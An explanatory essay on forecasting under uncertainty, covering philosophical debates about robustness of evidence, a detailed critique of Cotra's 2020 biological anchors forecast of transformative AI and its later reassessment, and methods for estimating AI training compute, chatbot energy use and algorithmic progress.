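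Now suppose a sponsor wants to give a dinner for every "serious" pianist in Chicago but hasn't said what that means. It might mean everyone who practises daily, for which the best estimate is 10,000, or everyone who performs for a living, for which it is 100. Each estimate again has a spread of 1, and the caterer considers the two meanings equally likely. The centre of the caterer's belief is also 1,000, but the variances are now

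total variance = variance within each meaning + variance between meanings = 1 + 1 = 2

which makes the spread 1.41, twice as wide as before.

Better surveys would help the caterer only a little. Even if they showed that exactly 10,000 people practise daily and exactly 100 perform for a living, the spread would still be 1, and an order for 1,000 dinners would certainly be wrong. The caterer needs to ask the sponsor. In general, only evidence about which hypothesis is right can remove the uncertainty that comes from having several. The 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of human-level AI combines its estimates in this second way, by dividing probability among rival hypotheses.

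The two operations are easy to confuse when the hypotheses happen to agree. If both meanings of "serious" gave 1,000, each with a spread of 1, the caterer would no longer need to know which meaning was right. But the spread would stay at 1 instead of falling to 0.71, because only one of the estimates answers the sponsor's question.

### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers call a result robust when several different methods support it. William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) is the classic defence of robustness. It opens with Charles Peirce's advice that reasoning should be like a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain. If each of five methods has a 20 percent chance of misleading us and they fail independently, the chance that all five mislead us is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance of a fault common to every method, like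 the power loss that stops all of a reactor's backup pumps, the chance that they all mislead us is at least 5 percent, however many methods we add.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that real methods rarely meet Wimsatt's condition. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals. These experiments shared nearly everything, including the water and the way he suspended the particles, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others. They were still informative because minerals are not alive, so the motion could not come from a vital force in pollen.

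On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Estimators can apply this without knowing how correlated their estimates are. They pick the error that worries them most and look for a second estimate that would have differed from the first if the first contained that error. For the two piano calculations, that could mean using tuners' invoices to find out how often people have their pianos tuned.

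Agreement between theoretical models is more controversial. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that when several simplified models give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with a model of predators and prey in which the average populations are

predators = r / a

prey = m / (a × b)

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so predators become scarcer and prey more common. If the model also limits how many prey the land can support, its endless population cycles disappear, but the pesticide still increases the number of prey relative to predators.

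Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves nothing about real animals. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But modellers use the method when they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, and then the models may agree because they share a mistake. Levins replied that biologists use observation both to choose the models' common core and to test its predictions. Weisberg accepts the objection for arbitrary sets of models, but argues that comparing similar models can identify the assumption responsible for the result. Biologists can then check whether that assumption holds for a particular population.

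Fermi estimates of unmeasured quantities are usually more like Levins's models than Perrin's experiments. When two of them agree, the first thing to look for is a factor or assumption they share.

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), Jacob Stegenga also has doubts about experiments. He accepts that Perrin's argument was convincing, but points out that different techniques can agree on something false. His example is the mesosome, a structure that appeared in bacteria under electron microscopes when samples were prepared in several different ways. Biologists now think the preparation produced it. Other philosophers use the same case to defend robustness, because further methods of preparation failed to show the structure and so exposed the mistake. Both accounts can be right about different stages of the research, which suggests that agreement is weak evidence until somebody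 has tried a method that could have disagreed.

Stegenga's main complaint is that methods usually disagree. When he wrote, clinicians believed that influenza spread by close contact, while mathematical models and the spread of infection aboard a grounded aircraft suggested that it travelled through the air. He argued that scientists have no systematic way to combine such different kinds of evidence, and that robustness is "worse than useless" in these cases. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* replies with examples from clinical research in which comparing methods remains useful even when they conflict.

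Perrin's own research supports that reply. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed suspended grains and concluded that Einstein's formula for how far they should drift did not apply. This cast doubt on the molecular explanation that Perrin thought he had established. According to Coko, Perrin measured the drift and rotation of grains mainly to resolve this conflict. His results agreed with the formula and gave him two more of his thirteen values.

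## The biological anchors forecast of human-level AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would be able to do most of what people do. Nobody knew how to build such a system, so she asked when somebody could afford the computing power to train one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) based its estimates of the computing required on biological quantities, which she called anchors. These included the computing that one brain performs while a person grows up and the computing that all animal brains performed during evolution.

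Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. "Human-level AI" is a looser name for roughly the same thing, and the difference matters when people argue about whether the forecast was right.

Cotra shared the report as a draft and warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that her numbers were "very much in flux". Even so, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thought the report had probably shaped the views of many AI safety researchers, although few people were likely to have read all of its 200 or more pages.

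### The brain's computing power

The first input came from Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. He put the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, each passing a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. Only the remaining factor, the number of operations per signal, lacks an agreed definition. Counting one operation per signal gives the same range in operations per second, while counting a hundred raises the top of the range to 2 × 10¹⁷.

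Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central figure. Yudkowsky cites two older estimates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10¹³ in 1988 by working out what the retina computes, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2001. The highest of the three figures is 2,000 times the lowest.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. She chose the factor of ten by judging how the AI designs of 2020 compared with nature's.

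### From running a model to training it

Training a model takes far more computing than running it for a second. Cotra's formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model performs per second of experience. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and K × P^α is the number of examples it has to learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience each example takes. H is about a second when a model learns to predict the next word, because the feedback comes at once, but it can be much longer when a model learns to run a company, because months may pass before anyone can tell whether a decision was good.

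One of Cotra's smaller examples shows the formula at work. Suppose a developer wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes an hour of play per example (H = 3,600 seconds), a model between a bee and a mouse in size (F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹), K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. That makes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and a training compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The report prints 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, but its answer is right only for 3 × 10⁹.)

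Cotra estimated a transformative model's number of parameters (P) from the FLOP per second it would use (F). Common designs perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time the model runs. She assumed that the model would run 0.1 to 10 times per second, because people speak two or three words per second and react in about a quarter of a second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, this gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

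Because P depends on F, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power enters the product twice. If the true figure is ten times higher, the model performs ten times as many operations per second. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 6.3 times as many examples. Together, these increases raise the training compute 63-fold. If the brain estimate is off by a factor of 100, which Carlsmith's inputs allow, the training compute estimate is off by a factor of about 4,000.

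The estimate is just as sensitive to the exponent α. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the number of examples by a factor of 9 for the video-game model, but by a factor of 28 for the transformative one. Researchers had measured α on models much smaller than the one Cotra was describing.

### Seconds or years?

Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

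Her case for long horizons starts with how slowly AI systems learned in 2020. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, had trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected for that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods.

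She also gave reasons for short horizons. Human trainers can reward behaviour whose benefits come later, much as parents reward children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Some long tasks mostly require short-horizon skills. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program beat human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

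A calculation in the report shows how little anyone could know about the average horizon. Suppose that a fraction q of the training examples teaches skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder teaches skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody had any way to measure q, yet the average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which is about 150,000 times longer.

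Cotra dealt with this by making three hypotheses (short, medium and long), each covering three orders of magnitude. The short one is centered on 32 seconds, the medium one on about 9 hours, and the long one on about a year.

### Six anchors

The three horizon lengths give three of the six anchors. The other three use biology differently.

The lifetime anchor assumes that AI can learn about as efficiently as a child. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations in total. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because human products tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She called this factor somewhat arbitrary.

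For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She put that period at 10¹⁶ seconds and assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

The genome anchor keeps the formula and a horizon of years, but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains.

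| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized model, short horizon | 10³¹ |
| Genome-sized model, long horizon | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized model, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized model, long horizon | 10³⁸ |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

These medians come from simulations in which α and the other inputs vary, so they can differ from the product of the central values. That product is 2 × 10³⁸ for the long horizon, close to the median, but for the short horizon it is about 20 times the median.

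Cotra also corrected the lifetime figure, reasoning that if 10²⁵ FLOP had been enough, some rich company would already have built a transformative model, or at least made a great deal of money from a weaker one. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used in the largest training run of 2019, and gave less weight to values from there up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, but barely changed the others.

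Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and divided her probability among them, giving the most combined weight to the three brain-sized models. She was sceptical of the lifetime and genome anchors. If the genome anchor were right, a model that learns new video games should have cost only a few million dollars, yet nobody had built one. She reserved 10 percent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

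David Roodman criticized that spread of belief when he reviewed a draft in April 2020, before the report was public. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main objection was to the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

### From computing power to dates

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting how much computing a developer could afford each year. The projection multiplies growth in spending, growth in the computing a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of her distribution that lies below the amount projected for that year.

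Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mostly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. A second source, which a colleague summarized for her, gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra thought both sources might be too optimistic, since researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model. She therefore assumed a slower rate of about 1.3-fold a year.

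She was open about how weak this was. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) quotes her warning that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had thought about them less than any other part of the model.

The forecast's median was about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives Cotra's best guess as an 18 percent chance by 2036 and 80 percent by 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) remembers the 2036 figure as roughly 15 percent. She also published a conservative version, with a 2 percent chance by 2036 and a median of 2090, and an aggressive one with a 45 percent chance by 2036.

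### Does biology say anything about timing?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is a mistake that better numbers can't fix. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on the hardware available, the knowledge available, and how much hardware AI requires at each level of knowledge. He says that only the first can be graphed neatly, that almost nothing is known about the third, and that ignorance of any one is enough to ruin the forecast.

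Yudkowsky's best example is Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow, because the brain's computing power did not determine when it would arrive.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts. He argues that the comparison is useless because AI uses electricity so differently from the way a brain uses food, and he expects the same of computation. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky replied that he would take an energy forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if its abilities had resembled an insect's at about the power an insect uses. He thinks something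 like this is true of computation. They therefore disagree about whether AI's abilities track the amount of computation it uses, which researchers can investigate.

Yudkowsky also complains that such forecasts always come out at about thirty years, a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median fits it exactly. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that a line drawn through them would have predicted more than thirty years for Cotra's. It may also have been reasonable to predict a few decades for several decades in a row. The complaint would still matter if Cotra's method gave thirty years regardless of the truth. But Yudkowsky would have to show that her inputs were skewed towards that answer, and he only hints at this when he calls algorithmic progress a conveniently adjustable parameter.

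Cotra's rate implied that AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Yudkowsky found it absurd that the methods of 2006 could match the AI of 2021 if given 50 times the computing. At the 3-fold yearly rate that Alexander reports for recent progress, efficiency would have grown about 14 million-fold over those fifteen years. The recent rate may not hold for the earlier period, but Yudkowsky was right that 50 was suspiciously small.

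### A ceiling or a best guess?

In his summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew of. He later defended it on narrower grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if a certain amount of computing would let researchers build transformative AI by brute force, it should arrive by about the time they can afford that much, or sooner if somebody finds a cheaper way. The forecast would then be a soft upper limit on the date.

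Treating Cotra's estimate as an upper limit on the compute needed for human-level AI answers much of Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argues that the first human-level AI will use some method Cotra hasn't imagined, but a method that needs less compute is consistent with an upper limit.

Yudkowsky replies that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue then objects that he is contradicting himself. If brute force would work but methods that need less computation will come first, Cotra's dates are predictably too late, which makes them informative. If brute force wouldn't work, her dates are uninformative, but there is no reason to call them too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection is partly fair and separates his two claims. He thinks the estimate is uninformative,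 and he also believes, for reasons of his own, that its dates are too late.

His guess about GPT-4 is hard to score. Models have improved a good deal since then, but partly because developers now let them compute for longer before they answer, which was not part of the design he had in mind.

Another weakness of the defence is that it treats Cotra's estimate as an upper limit, when she used it as a best guess. She agreed that cheaper ways of building transformative AI could bring it forward, but she thought that delays the model leaves out, such as gathering data, testing and satisfying regulators, would roughly cancel this out. A reader who accepts Karnofsky's version should expect transformative AI some time before 2050, but can't tell from it how long before.

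### What happened to growth

The growth rates are the part of the forecast that has since been tested. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Alexander uses Crox's figures to evaluate Cotra's assumptions too, because they were similar to Davidson's.

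Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices, and they ignored longer training runs, which added a little to the growth. Their large error was assuming that algorithmic progress would be 1.3-fold a year, when it was about 3-fold.

Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude. If the yearly growth factor is constant, the number of years needed to close the gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

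| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only spending, prices and run length corrected | 4.6 | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| As measured | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years. That correction accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale.

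About a third of the error in algorithmic progress came from Cotra's own adjustment. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7-fold a year without lowering it, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years. The other two-thirds came from Hernandez and Brown's rate itself. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

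Alexander gives 3.6 both for the growth Cotra expected in effective compute and for the growth Epoch measured in computing alone, so one of the two may be a mistake. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, the gap would have closed in 2042, well before her median of 2050. Closing it over the thirty years to 2050 would mean average growth of only 2.5-fold a year. Either her assumed growth slowed in later years or 3.6 is too high. If it is too high, her error was larger than the table implies.

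### Few inputs, and no ranges on them

The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the complicated model depended mostly on a single assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, enough computing for any of the anchors eventually becomes affordable, and the rest of the report affects only the date. Alexander never fully accepted this argument, because a forecast of the date is worth having and every forecast has background assumptions. But he thinks Nostalgebraist was broadly right, because the answer depended on very few inputs. Nostalgebraist had mentioned in passing that one of them, algorithmic progress, was based on a single paper about image recognition.

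Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide distribution but entered core growth inputs, including algorithmic progress, as single values. This is the same mistake as entering one number for each factor of the Drake equation, but it causes a larger error here because growth compounds. Using a yearly growth factor of 1.3 instead of 3.0 makes the result wrong by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by about seven orders of magnitude after twenty. That is as large as the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, on which Cotra had spent dozens of pages.

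A range would have helped even with the same central value. If she had treated the yearly growth factor of 3.6 as uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, the time to cross twelve orders of magnitude would have run from 14 to 47 years, with about a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range. The measured growth would have been only 1.6 spreads from the central value. Alexander notes that the published forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

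The conservative and aggressive versions were meant to cover such cases, and readers could also enter their own numbers in a spreadsheet. Both show how the forecast changes with an input, but not which input is most likely to be wrong, which in this case was the one the author had researched least.

### Was the method right after all?

Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound. When Crox puts the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gives 2030, which matches what many people in the field now expect. With one input corrected, a forecast from 2020 would have looked far-sighted. Progress came mainly from computing power, as Cotra had assumed when many people doubted it. In July 2020 she also described how a company might automate customer service by training a model on internet text, refining it on recorded calls and improving it with human ratings.

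He isn't troubled by the strangeness of the anchors because he thinks the highest and lowest cancel out and the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days, is near the middle. He argues that removing all the others would barely change the median. The table of anchors supports this, since the six medians average 10³⁴·³ and the medium-horizon anchor is at 10³⁴·⁵. But the match depends on which extremes are included. Without the evolution and long-horizon anchors, the average would fall to about 10³¹·⁸, which would bring the date forward by more than four years at the assumed growth rate.

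A critic replied with a story about an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent. The economist's low case is the return of Christ, which ends all work, and the high case is the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. Hearing that the two cancel out would not reassure a prime minister, who would wonder about the rest of the forecast. The critic sees the role of worms in the evolution anchor as a similar warning. More than 90 percent of the anchor's computing happens in creatures like nematodes, and it is hard to see what any individual worm's nervous system contributed to human intelligence.

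The objection is fair to the evolution anchor, which has an undefined factor because no fact about the past determines whose brains count as part of the search that produced ours. It is weaker against the medium-horizon anchor, which doesn't count worm brains and has to be judged separately. The critic's deeper point is that spreading belief over several hypotheses helps only if the person proposing them has some understanding of the subject, since the truth may not be on the list. Cotra's 10 percent for "none of the above" covers only the case in which all the anchors are too low.

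Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Alexander thinks it hasn't, while the critic points to test-time compute, which means letting a model work for longer on each question. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet progress sped up. Another participant answered that the gain from test-time compute is small next to the many orders of magnitude that came from training, and that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the change weakened the link between training compute and ability, which the forecast relies on, but did not replace the kind of AI that Cotra had in mind.

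Yudkowsky responded with an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by marking one spot with chalk, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky compares a 169-page report to the $5 mark, and thinks all that counts is whether each step is valid and the answer is right.

By that standard it is too early to declare a winner. He said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late, and if current expectations are correct, he was right. But he gave no date of his own (Karnofsky inferred a median somewhere between 2025 and 2040), and he held that nobody could get more than about two years' warning. Predicting the direction of an error is much easier than predicting a distribution over years. Being right about the direction also doesn't show that biology is uninformative, as he claimed, because most of the error found so far was in the growth rates, which have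 nothing to do with biology.

### The compute requirement is still untested

Alexander defends the method on the grounds that 2030 matches current expectations, but those expectations are themselves forecasts. Nobody has yet built a system that multiplies the world's economic growth by ten, so nobody knows how much computing that takes. One defender of the original report argues that its dates have not failed when judged by that tenfold increase, and still puts the median date at about 2045.

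The expectations may not be independent of the model either. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly built on Cotra's framework for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, though he replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. When a corrected version of her model agrees with people who learned to think about the question from her model, that is weaker evidence than agreement with independent forecasts would be.

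Even if the expectations were accurate, they would hardly test the anchors. The next table shows when steady growth from the 10²³ FLOP of the largest models in 2020 would reach each anchor's median.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
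| All of evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Alexander describes current expectations as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. At the measured growth rate, every anchor except the lifetime one gives a date in that range, although the lowest and highest of these five differ by ten orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10⁴⁵ FLOP would also give a date in that range. When growth is this fast, large differences in the requirement change the date by only a few years, so a forecaster can get the date nearly right with a requirement that is wrong by a factor of a million.

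If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, it passed the lifetime anchor's median in 2025, yet economic growth has not accelerated sharply. This is only weak evidence against that anchor, because Cotra gave it a long tail of higher values.

Alexander thinks another anchor has already failed. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and then checks whether a model can do it. When Alexander wrote, models could handle tasks of several hours, and he concluded that the anchor with a horizon of seconds "is ruled out". But he confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience each training example takes. Cotra had listed ways that training on short steps might produce a model that can do long tasks. If models trained largely to predict the next word now complete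 work that takes people hours, that is some evidence for short horizons.

Her formula does make smaller predictions that people could check before transformative AI exists. For example, it predicts that training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers find that it takes far more or far less, they will have learned something about the compute requirement itself.

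## Estimating AI capability from computing power today

Most of the error found so far in the 2020 forecast of human-level AI came from its growth rates, which researchers can now measure better. To estimate capability from hardware, they still have to work out a model's training compute, adjust it for algorithmic progress, and judge what a model with that much effective compute can do. Each step is less certain than the one before.

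### Counting operations

When a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, outsiders can often work it out in one of two ways. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database of AI models, illustrates the hardware method with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that completes pictures. OpenAI reported that training took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip:

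2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. The 0.3 is a guess at utilization, but a fairly safe one, since large training runs usually achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster than longer ones. For the medical model MedBERT, uncertainty about the number format could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

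The other method starts from the size of the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. Epoch AI prefers counting operations this way when it has the data, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

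The formula is an approximation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) described an early language model with 213 million parameters that processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, for which the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The formula's estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, mainly because 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables that require almost no arithmetic.

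Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much it had to assume. The spreads below follow from its 90 percent ranges.

| Grade | 90% range | Spread | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 0.3 | Only the utilization is a guess |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | 0.6 | The number format is unknown too |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | 0.9 | The number of chips and the training time are guesses |

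GPT-4 is in the last group, because Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. If these ranges are as overconfident as most people's, the typical error for such a model is a factor of about 70 instead of 8. A factor of 70 is probably too pessimistic, since nobody can train a model on more chips than they could buy.

One check supports the overall trend. Epoch AI multiplied chip speed, number of chips and training time for the models with data on all three, and found that the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the 4.17-fold growth in its figures for training compute. Some of the training-compute figures come from the same hardware data, which makes the match weaker evidence. The product leaves out utilization, so the match suggests that utilization hasn't changed much.

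When hardware and model size are both secret, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from test scores to the compute a model probably needed. It warns researchers to leave those estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because including them would count the same evidence twice.

### Energy per chatbot query

In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimated, with similar arithmetic, that ChatGPT needed about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity to answer a question using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model at the time. The most widely quoted figure was then 3 watt-hours, from a 2023 estimate by Alex de Vries. Company figures published later in 2025 allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate.

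| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the answer | 500 | Deliberately high; one large set of chats averaged about 260 |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | Two for each of 100 billion active parameters, a guess |
| Peak speed of an H100 chip | 989 trillion per second | Published |
| Utilization | 10% | Inferred from prices |
| Power per chip, with its share of the data centre | 1,050 watts | 70% of a peak of 1,500 watts |

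The answer takes 10¹⁴ operations. At a tenth of its peak speed, the chip does them in about one second, which uses 0.29 watt-hours at 1,050 watts.

The utilization figure shows how indirect evidence can support a guess. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to run, so companies compete to offer it cheaply. At full utilization, a million tokens would cost them about 22 cents in chip rental, but they charged $3.50 on average. If their profits were small, they were using about 6 percent of the chips' peak speed.

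In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for its median Gemini prompt in May 2025, according to Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026). Both figures are within about 25 percent of Epoch AI's estimate and are roughly a tenth of the old estimate.

The three numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Altman gave an average, with no method and no list of what he counted. Google's figure is a median, so it doesn't reflect how much energy the longest requests use, and it covers a different company's models. Epoch AI's figure is for a typical text question. Epoch AI estimates that a question about a 200-page document could take almost 40 watt-hours, and a small share of such requests would raise an average a good deal.

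The date of an estimate matters too. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so the figure a year earlier was about 8 watt-hours. If the decline was steady, the figure fell by a factor of 2.4 every three months. An estimate for Gemini that was correct in February could therefore have missed the May figure by more than Epoch AI's estimate did.

The close match also doesn't confirm the individual factors. Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for several of them. The same calculation gives about 0.08 watt-hours, a quarter of Altman's figure, when it uses the measured average length and Epoch AI's central guess for the model's size. Something else must have made up the difference, perhaps lower utilization or longer queries than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI had said that other reasonable assumptions could give results from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

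The check supports the order of magnitude, and therefore most of Epoch AI's criticism of the 3 watt-hour figure. De Vries had relied on a calculation that assumed 2,000 tokens per answer and older chips. Global Footprint Network points out that he was instead estimating what ChatGPT's infrastructure might be consuming in 2023. A later figure from Epoch AI, 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, doesn't contradict the 0.3 watt-hour figure because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

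### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how well models perform, because chip specifications don't show it. Their estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for language models released between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They started with a known formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. They then adjusted the formula so that each parameter and each token of text counted for more every year, and found the rate of increase that best fitted the data. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, which is roughly 3-fold progress a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in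 which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

Prediction error is a poor guide to what people want from a model, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale. The researchers assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, then estimated both from 1,324 scores. Most of the 179 models had scores on only some of the tests, but the overlaps let the researchers compare them. Their main estimate of progress was 6-fold a year, and two other methods gave 10-fold and 20-fold.

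MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability somebody has already achieved. For each level of capability, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted toward the lines the author trusts most gives 60-fold.

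| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Predicting text | 240 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | Scores on many tests | 7,800 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Catching up | 1 million |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | Catching up | 780 million |

Compounded over five years, the highest and lowest rates give results that differ by a factor of 3.2 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Part of the gap exists because the rates measure different things. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. A developer trying to build the most capable model has no better model to copy. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast the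 frontier with the 60-fold rate, even if that rate accurately measured catching up.

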